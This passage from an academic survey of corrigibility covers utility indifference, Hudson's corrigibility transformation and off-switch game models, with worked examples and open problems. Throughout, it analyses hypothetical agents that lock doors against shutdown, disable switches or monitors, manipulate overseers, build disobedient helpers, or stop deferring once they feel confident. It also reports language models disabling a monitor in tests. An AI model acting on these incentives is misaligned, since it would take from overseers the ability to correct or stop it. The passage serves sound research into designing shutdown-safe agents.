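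Soares and colleagues, whose own coin pays 10 or 0, call this managing the news. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise evidential decision theory, on which an action can be worth taking because it would be a good sign. (Agents that ignore how likely each trajectory-length is can manage the news too.)

The agent has no interest in the chance of a press, but the arm is attractive to it because of when the arm presses the button. The same incentive can also lead the agent to prevent presses. If people tend to shut the agent down just after it receives what it regards as good news, it gains by changing that habit.

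The robot can have this incentive without holding odd beliefs. Suppose people press the button half the time, whatever the coin does. The robot then collects 20 in a quarter of cases. If it could make all those presses follow bad results, it would collect 20 in half of cases. So any agent that gets the same compensation for a shutdown after a good result as after a bad one would rather shut down after a bad one. One remedy is to set the compensation after the coin lands, so that a shutdown after a bad result earns only the value of the lost task, which is zero.

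### Acting as if no press will come

The other remedy changes what "no press" means in the calculation. The compensated robot treats the lack of a press as evidence about the coin. A causal version instead calculates what would happen if something held the button up and left everything else as it was, which statisticians write as do(no press). The coin then stays fair, the arm is worth 10 minus its cost, and the robot doesn't build it.

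Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish several techniques that are easy to confuse. One makes an agent act as if some event will never happen. The agent gets a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so it plans only for the cases in which the event does not. The proof requires that the agent can't influence the event, because otherwise it might try to get or avoid the constant reward. An agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

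Another technique deals with events that the agent can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert, and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear one. The robot gives everyone a wristband, since more wristbands mean more drinks. In one case in a hundred, a human checks the guest's age. The technique counts the drinks reward only in those cases, and rewards or penalises the robot according to what the human finds. The robot can't influence which guests the human checks or how old they are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

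Armstrong and O'Rourke's third technique is a corrective payment when an agent switches from one reward to another. It equals what the agent could still have earned under the old reward, minus what it now expects to earn under the new one. Because the payment reflects everything the agent has seen by the time of the switch, a bad coin toss lowers it. They prove that the agent pursues the old reward optimally until the switch and the new one afterwards, so it still does nothing beforehand to prepare for the new reward. They note that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective payment, and suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward to make the arrangement more stable.

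*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests a similar correction term in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds before people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one it builds afterward. Electric cars always give a reward of 1. People will press the button after six steps unless the agent uses some of its capacity to lobby for a delay. Without the correction term, the agent lobbies whenever it has any power to do so. With the term, it builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, at every level of lobbying power Holtman compares.

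Holtman puts the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can change it or lose it, and attributes part of the 2015 paper's negative result to a model in which nothing can change the utility function. Holtman's correction subtracts the reward that a properly working agent would get after the shutdown button is pressed. An agent with a corrupted goal would get less than that and lose the difference, so the agent has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. The full design needs more correction terms as the toy world becomes more complex, but Holtman concludes that it meets all five of the 2015 conditions in worlds without hostile forces.

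Excluding hostile forces matters because a simulated stranger can bribe the agent with six petrol cars, though not with four, to delete its correction term. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. The basic correction also does not remove other motives for disabling the button. If disabling it happens to raise output by 1% in that step, the agent may well do so. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, claims only that a more general safety layer suppresses the dangerous incentive partially, and sometimes fully.

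An agent that acts as if no one will press the shutdown button also makes bad plans. Suppose its owner has announced that they will shut it down on Thursday. Someone offers the agent a contract that pays 1 if it finishes a job by Friday and costs its owner 1,000 if it doesn't. The agent signs because it ignores the only cases in which its owner would owe the penalty.

### Preparing for a press without wanting one

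Designers could withhold some of the compensation if shutdown fails, but this would give the robot an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed. Suppose the robot loses 5 units of utility if someone presses the button and its motors keep running, and the chance of a press is 0.5. It would then give up as much as 2.5 units to replace the broken relay, or to make sure that nobody presses the button. If locking the door takes less utility than replacing the relay, it locks the door. To remove that incentive, designers must penalize the robot for the broken relay by the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button.

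Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an objective with this property. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

½E[*T* | do(no press)] + ½E[*S* | do(press)]

The weights stay at one half however likely a press is. Replacing the relay is now worth ½ × 9.9 + ½ × 2 = 5.95, while leaving it broken is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. The agent therefore replaces it, and makes its cranes obey for the same reason. It gains nothing from the arm, because the arm doesn't affect whether the button is pressed in either imagined case. Taylor shows how to get nearly the same result with an ordinary utility function. On rare random occasions, a hidden device either jams the button or presses it, and the agent cares only about what happens on those occasions.

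Taylor's two problems arise because the agent disregards nearly everything that will really happen. The agent acts as if a button press had nothing to do with whether people want one, so anyone with normal beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and usually lose. It also cares about cases in which people push the button but it doesn't work. People might then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, so it has a reason to manipulate them into not resisting. Taylor doubts that telling people not to resist is a realistic solution.

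Another gap appears if the objective concerns the button itself. If the button jams, the agent has no reason to free it, because people's pushing makes no difference in either imagined case. Designers can close this gap by having the objective intervene on the human's request rather than on the button, so that the agent has to maintain everything between the request and its own shutdown.

### A definition of human control

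Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, place it there. In their model the agent acts, a human either asks for shutdown or doesn't, the agent acts again, and it then shuts down or carries on. Shutdown counts only if every agent that it has built shuts down too. Their example is a chatbot that wants long conversations and can manipulate its user into staying. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

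- Obedience: if the human were to ask for shutdown, the agent would be certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the agent shut down. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
- Caution: the human's expected utility would be at least zero if the agent shut down, where zero is a neutral level.

Without the last condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible human would never dare to turn it off.

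Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and the agent obeys. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least zero.

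In *shutdown alignment*, by contrast, the agent shuts down whenever that would leave the human better off, whether or not anyone has asked. A chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what they really want and do that, and still count as shutdown aligned. If the user changed their mind and simply wanted obedience, the chatbot would leave them worse off than having no chatbot. Obedience and vigilance together protect the human against every such change of mind, as long as the human stays vigilant afterward.

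Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference yields a weak form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests it actually receives, under four assumptions. Whatever the agent does first, it must keep the human vigilant and leave itself able to obey. The human must always be able to give either answer, and shutdown must always be harmless. Requiring the agent to remain able to obey assumes away the problem of disobedient successors.

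Causal indifference requires much less. If its best policies keep the human vigilant and satisfy caution, and at least one obedient policy exists, then a large enough penalty for failing to shut down yields full shutdown instructability. Such an agent avoids building helpers that would ignore a request. It also has no use for the arm, because its objective excludes any influence it has on the request. Causal indifference therefore avoids all three of the compensated agent's failures, but it leads to the bad bets and the motive to prevent resistance.

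Indifference has another defect, which Carey and Everitt demonstrate with a small counterexample. A human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and the agent gets a little extra reward for manipulating them. A manipulated human may not request a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human, whose expected utility is then −¼. Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence the request in order to stay on, but it doesn't remove other motives to mislead the human or give the agent a motive to keep them well informed.

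### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first gives the agent two versions of each action, one that refuses any change to its goal, including shutdown, and one that accepts it. Because the agent can refuse without giving anything up, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent changes by other means. Hudson then changes the agent's reward so that the agent prefers to accept.

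Let *Q*(*a*, refuse) be the total future reward, by the standards of the original task, that the agent predicts if it takes action *a*, refuses any change and carries on with that task. The new rewards are

*R*(*a*, refuse) = *Q*(*a*, refuse)

*R*(*a*, accept) = *Q*(*a*, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small bonus. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect, and it gives no weight to later rewards. All its foresight is in the prediction *Q*.

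In the robot example, the chance of a press is 0.5 if the robot leaves the door alone and 0.1 if it locks the door. Locking the door lowers utility by 1 in every case, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Value for the original task | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Lock the door, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Leave the door, accept | 6 | 10.5 |
| Lock the door, accept | 8.2 | 9.5 |

The original robot ignores the button. If its designers only forbade it to ignore the button, it would lock the door, because locking it scores 8.2 rather than 6. Under the new reward, it leaves the door alone and shuts down when the button is pressed.

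Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same under a guarantee that changes sent through official channels would leave its goal intact. The main theorem has two parts. First, for any original goal that doesn't value which goal the agent has, the transformed goal is corrigible. Second, if the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal, the transformed agent can take the same actions as the original apart from accepting changes, and so does equally well at the task up to the first request. The proof of the first part is short. The new reward depends on a prediction about refusing, and a guarantee against changes makes no difference to an agent that refuses them anyway. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal does better on the original task when such a guarantee holds, and that the transformed agent lets people interrupt it halfway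 through an action.

Hudson tested the method by training small neural networks in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent must cross two tiles on its way to a target, and each tile shuts it down 90% of the time unless it has pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile counts as an official channel. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, compared with 6% for standard agents. Agents that could not refuse never accepted a shutdown, and they disabled the official tile in 62.5% of runs. When the official channel was already disabled, every transformed agent reached the target.

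In the second world, agents earn rewards for picking fruit, but picking certain unripe fruit usually triggers a change of goal. The transformed agents accepted the change about 95 to 98% of the time, depending on the amount of fruit, while standard agents accepted it about 5% of the time. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid the fruit that triggers the change. A large bonus for accepting changes worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

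Hudson also tested the idea on language models, and the share of runs in which they disabled a monitor fell from 73% to 1%. This result is weaker evidence because the prompt told the models not to disable the monitor but to act as though they would.

Neither grid world has a worn-out relay, a helper to build or a coin to bet on, so the three failures have to be checked on paper. With the worn-out relay, the transformed robot does no better than the compensated one. It predicts 9.9 if it replaces the relay and 10 if it doesn't, because a robot that refuses to shut down has no use for the relay. The bonus doesn't help, since the robot gets it for accepting changes now and gives no weight to being able to accept them later. Hudson's performance guarantee implies the same result, because a transformed robot that acts like the original will skip any repair the original would skip. Hudson warns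 that designers should attach at least a small penalty to disrupting the official channels, but a repair that takes any resources is still not worth it to the robot.

Hudson extends the method to successor agents. The agent can refuse changes on behalf of all the agents it creates without losing any utility by doing so, so it no longer prefers disobedient helpers to obedient ones. Hudson then subtracts a penalty from *Q* for every action that creates an agent that has a non-corrigible goal or might itself create such agents. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst possible values of *Q*, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. In a second theorem, Hudson proves that the resulting goal passes corrigibility on without reducing performance. But performance is measured against the penalised task, so the theorem doesn't count what the agent loses by forgoing a useful but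 disobedient helper.

The theorem also assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition for later work and suggests, for now, listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. If the robot builds a disobedient helper in a way that isn't on the list, it receives no penalty. Soares and colleagues see this weakness in all penalties for specific kinds of misbehaviour.

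The transformation does best on managing the news, which Hudson doesn't discuss. A robot that refuses to shut down carries on after a bad coin toss and earns 0, whether or not an arm has pressed the button. If it builds an arm, it still predicts 10, minus the payoff lost by building it, so it has no reason to build one.

That result depends on refusal having no bad consequences for the robot, but people may react when a robot ignores them. Suppose the owner would respond to a refusal by cutting off the building's power, which leaves the robot with 2. It now predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if it leaves the door alone and refuses, and 8.2 if it locks the door and refuses. So it locks the door, and then accepts any press that still gets through. Its goal is corrigible by Hudson's definition, because a guarantee that the goal will survive changes neither number. This is another form of Taylor's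 problem with resistance. To avoid it, designers would have to make the robot predict what would happen if it refused and nobody reacted.

### Open questions

**Can one utility function avoid all three failures?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent maximises the expectation of a single utility function, using its real beliefs. A fixed rule constructs that function from any task utility, any shutdown utility and the agent's model of the world, without a list of forbidden actions or a device that works the button at random. The agent can damage the path from a request to its shutdown, build a helper that ignores requests, or make requests depend on good or bad news.
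- *To prove or refute:* Some such rule produces an agent that shuts down on request, will pay up to a stated amount to keep the path intact and its helpers obedient, and pays nothing to influence whether or when people ask. The agent also turns down bets on people's intentions that lose on its real beliefs. An impossibility proof would show that no rule achieves all of this.
- *Nearest known result:* Soares and colleagues' theorem rules out any agent that ranks its first actions exactly by expected task utility given no press, since it would pay nothing for obedience. Causal indifference avoids the three failures, but it replaces the agent's real beliefs about requests and accepts bad bets.

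**Can a rule for successor agents do without a list?**

- *Assumptions:* Hudson's second theorem applies, except that nobody tells the agent which actions create agents that resist changes. The agent can predict the results of each action, including what would happen if people later sent a request to shut down.
- *To prove or refute:* A condition on those predictions can replace the list, so that the agent never creates a resisting agent, directly or through a chain of helpers, but still builds useful obedient ones. A helper that meets the condition and later builds a resisting agent would be a counterexample.
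- *Nearest known result:* Hudson's theorem with the list in place, and Carey and Everitt's result on causal indifference, which assumes a model that already records whether every helper has shut down.

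## The off-switch game with human error and private information

Utility indifference removes an agent's interest in whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In the off-switch game, a robot does better, by its own standards, if a human can stop it. The robot's only goal is to serve the human, but it isn't sure what the human wants, so it can benefit from letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and worked out when this reasoning holds.

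### The game and its main theorem

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- *Act*: it takes the action without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is *U*.
- *Switch off*: it shuts itself down. The payoff is 0.
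- *Defer*: it announces the action and waits. The human either allows it, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The human and the robot get the same payoff. Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4. If the robot acts without deferring, the expected payoff is ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1. If it defers, a rational human allows the action when it is worth 6 and stops it when it is worth −4, so the expected payoff is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3.

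The general proof is just as short. A rational human allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring pays whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That is never less than *U*, which is what acting pays, and never less than 0, which is what switching off pays. Taking expectations gives

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the robot thinks *U* might be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than acting, because the human prevents some losses, and strictly better than switching off, because the human allows some gains.

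This depends on a link between the human's decision and *U*. If lightning rather than a human switched the robot off, deferring would be worth some fraction of E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. For a human of any kind, deferring and acting differ only in cases where the human would stop the robot, and deferring and switching off differ only in cases where the human would let it continue. Deferring is therefore best when two conditions hold:

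- The action has an expected value of zero or less, given that the human would stop it.
- The action has an expected value of zero or more, given that the human would allow it.

A rational human who knows *U* guarantees both. Human error and private information can break either one.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the action is worth. Deferring is now worth

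½(1 − *e*) × 6 + ½*e* × (−4) = 3 − 5*e*

Acting is still worth 1, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4. More generally, let *G* be the expected gain from good actions and *L* the expected loss from bad ones, each weighted by its probability. Here *G* is 3 and *L* is 2. The robot defers as long as

*e* ≤ min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

This limit is at most one half and is close to zero when the robot is nearly sure whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in a corollary that a completely certain robot defers only to a human who never errs. They don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

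People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability

*π*(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

The human is almost perfectly rational when *β* is near zero and chooses almost at random when *β* is very large. In the example, the robot defers until *β* reaches about 12.8. At that point the human stops the good action 38% of the time and allows the bad one 42% of the time.

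If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The formula follows from subtracting the larger of *μ* and 0 from both sides of a standard identity for normal distributions, E[*Uπ*(*U*)] = *μ*E[*π*(*U*)] + *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)]. The formula's first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose decisions depend on *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. Its second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

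In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it became worse at choosing what to propose. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, although the formula might suggest making it as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

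Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without normal distributions and allow any pattern of error. They represent a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed, so that ordinary game theory applies. The robot then needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. (The second term of their printed formula for deferring contains the chance of a correct decision. Their proof uses the chance of a wrong one, which is right.)

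The two kinds of human error affect the robot's incentive to defer differently. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability *e*₁ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *e*₂, deferring is worth 3(1 − *e*₁) − 2*e*₂. The robot has no reason to bypass a careless human who allows everything, because deferring to them is the same as acting. It does have a reason to bypass a nervous human who stops every bad action but also more than two thirds of the good ones, because deferring is then worth less than acting.

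### Learning from a person's choices

These models take the robot's uncertainty as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a signalling game to model how the robot learns what it knows. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here, the human's private information is a utility function, and the message is a list of the human's past choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to update its beliefs and looks for an option that improves on the human's current plan. It can carry out the new option, leave the current plan in place or defer to the human. A human who struggles to tell similar options apart sometimes picks the worse one, both in the message and when the robot defers.

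The results, which first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), agree with those of the original game:

| | Robot is certain | Robot is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Human makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations.

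Asking also takes up the human's time. If this lowers the payoff from deferring by *c*, the robot defers only when the advantage of deferring would otherwise be at least *c*. With a rational human, the robot in the example would defer as long as *c* is at most 2. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, so it won't defer even to a rational human if *c* is positive.

Apparent human error may come from how the question was put. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats, and the first is better by 3 on rent and worse by 2 on location. If they give weight *w* to rent and 1 − *w* to location, they prefer the first flat when 3*w* is greater than 2(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.4. But they have no settled view about the weights. If *w* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 each time they have to choose, they pick the first flat 60% of the time and the second 40%.

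A robot that assumes a single utility function treats these reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the weights vary a little around an average, a fully rational person with two aims looks to the robot like a person with one aim who makes random errors. The apparent errors are largest when the aims conflict. A robot with no uncertainty therefore never defers to this person. The same problem affects language model training, since developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable.

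Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say so, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other option is better on every aim. This is a weaker guarantee than the original theorem. If the robot's proposal and the current plan are incomparable, the person keeps the current plan, but carrying out the proposal isn't dominated either. The robot needs a further rule telling it to defer in such cases. (The same paper also ranks shutdown above the task, which is a separate proposal.)

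### When the robot's model is wrong

All these results assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* drops that assumption. The off-switch game comes from a wider framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns a human's goal while helping to achieve it. In Carey's game, a safe option is always worth 1 to the human. A risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on what the human wants. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, and the robot counts the −50 as 54.

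The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever it learns about the human, and it ignores any instruction to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the human never gains more than 2 in a game, the human's expected payoff is negative. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty robot can choose a course of action that leaves nobody able to give the instruction.

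A less dramatic error than a reversed sign can also leave the human worse off. Suppose the robot in the main example is wrongly certain that its action is worth 6, and knows that its human errs 1% of the time. It values acting at 6 and deferring at 5.94, so it acts. The human gets 1 on average, rather than the 2.95 that deferring would give.

A designer could try to make the robot unsure about its own programming too, so that it treats an instruction to stop as evidence of a bug. Carey objects that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that nobody can compute with so many possibilities. Milli and colleagues suggest a more practical safeguard: the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey responds that a safeguard against some errors leaves the robot exposed to others.

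The theorem is still valid despite this objection, but it loses much of its practical appeal. People want an off switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake that nobody has noticed, and the theorem's assumptions are most likely to fail in that case.

### Why deference can run out

A robot with a correct model may also stop deferring. Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot defers only to get information. Once it has learned everything it can from the human, it has no reason to wait for permission.

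A single answer can be enough. Suppose the robot in the example faces the same choice twice, the action has the same unknown value both times, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot defers in the first round and the human allows the action. The robot is now 90% sure that the action is worth 6. In the second round, acting is worth

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5

and deferring is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−4) = 4.82

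So the robot acts without asking. If the human objected this time, the two answers would cancel out and return the robot to even odds, where it would still prefer acting to switching off. No answer could change its decision, and obeying a mistaken one would make the outcome worse. The same is true at any error rate between zero and the original limit of 0.4.

The robot might also learn without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if it has other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. For example, if the robot could judge the action from the human's emails with an error rate of 5%, using its own judgement would be worth 2.75, compared with 2.5 for deferring.

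One reply is that the human benefits too, since 5 is more than 4.82. This is true if the robot's model is correct. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore most worrying when combined with Carey's, because a robot that has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion has no reason to let anyone correct it.

The other reply is that people continue to have new information for the robot, because their preferences change and they may know facts about the world that it doesn't. Suppose there is some chance that the action's value is redrawn at even odds between the two rounds. The robot asks again if that chance is above about 11%. This gives it a lasting reason to defer only if the human remains a good enough source of new information.

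### Robots that would rather not ask

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether robots will want the human's information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, provided that it maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule. Neth points out that agents can rationally refuse free evidence if they give extra weight to the worst outcomes or use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. An agent that suspects it might update incorrectly can also refuse, and a realistic robot should suspect this, because exact updating is computationally intractable.

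These points matter less in the basic game than in general. If the human is rational and knows *U*, deferring does at least as well as either alternative, whatever *U* is. A robot doesn't need exact probabilities to see this, and even a very cautious one has no reason to refuse. It doesn't have to update its beliefs either, because the human makes the decision and the robot carries it out. So Neth's concern about the value of learning matters only when the human might err or might not know *U* exactly.

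Even then, caution need not lead a robot to override people. Suppose a robot values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. It values acting in the main example at −4 + 0.25 × 10 = −1.5, so it prefers to switch itself off. If the human errs with probability *e*, it values deferring at 1.5 − 7*e* + 2.5*e*², which is above zero until *e* reaches about 0.23. This robot stops deferring at a lower error rate than one that maximises expected utility, but it then switches itself off. In any version of the game where *U* has only two possible values, one good and one bad, this sort of caution never makes a robot override a human to whom it would otherwise defer.

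Neth has another objection that applies to ordinary expected utility maximisers. An assistant called Rob is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice would have an expected value of 40.5 if Rob were sure to hear her answer correctly. By the formula for *e* above, Rob books without asking if it would mishear her more than about 1.2% of the time. Noisy speech recognition could easily have an error rate that high, so ordinary mishearing may be enough to make a confident robot stop deferring.

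In response to such objections, Benavoli and colleagues argue that approximate updating still works much better than ignoring uncertainty, and that their model already allows for mistaken answers. They accept that a robot might decide not to update on what people tell it, and call this an open issue.

### When each side knows something different

So far, the human has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation:

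1. Chance picks a state *S* from a known distribution. The human and the robot each receive an observation that depends on *S*.
2. The robot acts, switches itself off or waits.
3. If the robot waits, the human allows the action or stops it.
4. Both players get *u*ₐ(*S*) if the action goes ahead and *u*ₒ(*S*) if it doesn't.

A policy tells a player what to do after each observation. Garber and colleagues study optimal pairs of policies, the pairs that give the highest expected payoff. (Nayebi later builds on this game in a proposal that ranks deference above the task.)

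In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays the following:

| Human sees | Robot sees legacy code | Robot sees modern code |
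|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human allows it. The expected payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The players do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. The human's policy stays the same, and the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies, so the robot avoids shutdown even with a perfectly rational human. With legacy code, the human would make the wrong decision in both cases, stopping the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allowing it on version 2.0, where it fails. The action is worth 3 when the human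 would stop it, which violates the first of the two conditions for deferring.

Garber and colleagues show that this can't happen when the robot's observation is redundant, meaning that it carries no information about the state beyond what the human's observation already contains. In that case, some optimal policy pair has the robot always waiting. To prove this, first suppose that the robot sees exactly what the human sees. The human can then make every decision at least as well as the two of them together, so the robot can always wait. The robot's real observation is at best a noisy copy of the human's. Adding noise can't raise the best possible payoff, and the human can still make every decision, so always waiting remains optimal.

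The result generalizes the original off-switch game, because the human needs to know only as much as the robot does, not the whole state. The converse formalizes Yudkowsky's objection by showing that if the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never waits for the human.

### More information and less deference

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less, even though a robot can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. They also prove that extra information never lowers the best possible payoff.

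In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Human sees | Robot sees code A | Robot sees code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot always waits. The human allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the full number, they can also allow the code on version 1.1, which is good with code B but bad with code A. The robot now does best by running code A without asking and waiting with code B. The human then stops only code B on version 1.0, which avoids the −5. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the robot waits only half the time.

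Taking information away from the robot can have the same effect. In another example, a robot fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the robot can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

The examples still work if the human infers nothing from the robot's decision to wait. With such a human, however, extra information can lower the payoff, from 1/2 to 1/3 in one of Garber and colleagues' examples.

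If the robot could tell the human everything it sees, some optimal policy pair would have it always defer. In the first file example, the human would then approve only code that works, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But a limited channel can make the robot defer less than it would with no channel. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example in which the robot makes one of three observations, A₁, A₂ and A₃, with probabilities *p*, *p* and 1 − 2*p*, and the human makes one of four equally likely observations.

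Each entry below is the payoff for acting multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation. One entry has been corrected from 1 in the published table to 1.5. With the published value, a robot that always defers can do equally well, so the drop in deference isn't strict.

| Human sees | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B₂ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B₃ | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

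- *No messages*: the robot always waits. The human allows the action only after B₄, for a payoff of 30/4 = 7.5. Acting alone after A₃ would lower this to 29.5/4.
- *Two possible messages*: the robot waits after A₁ and A₂, tells the human which it saw, and acts alone after A₃. The payoff is (15 + 15 + 9.5)/4 = 9.875. If it always waited, it would have to use one message for two observations, and could get at most 39/4 = 9.75.
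- *Three possible messages*: the robot reports exactly what it saw and always waits, for a payoff of 41.5/4 = 10.375.

With two messages, the robot defers with probability 2*p*, which can be arbitrarily small. It has three possible observations to report but only two messages, so it uses both messages for the observations where the human's help is most valuable. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which restricting what the human can say to the robot makes the robot defer less.

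Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids shutdown only when this raises the human's own payoff may still be a problem, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. A human may also value being consulted in itself, or want protection in case the robot has misjudged the payoffs. The examples show that designers can't get that protection just by adding a communication channel or giving people more data. They would have to check how the change affects the robot's best policy. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general, but small games are easy to solve by listing every policy.

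### Open questions

**Does deference survive repeated play?**

- *Assumptions:* A human and a robot play the off-switch game for many rounds. The human makes independent errors at a known rate, and the value of the action changes between rounds at a known rate. The robot's beliefs are correct, asking is free, and the robot can disable its switch permanently at any point.
- *To prove or refute:* Whenever the robot would defer in a single round, there is a rate of change above which it defers in every round and below which it eventually stops. A case in which faster change makes the robot defer less would refute this.
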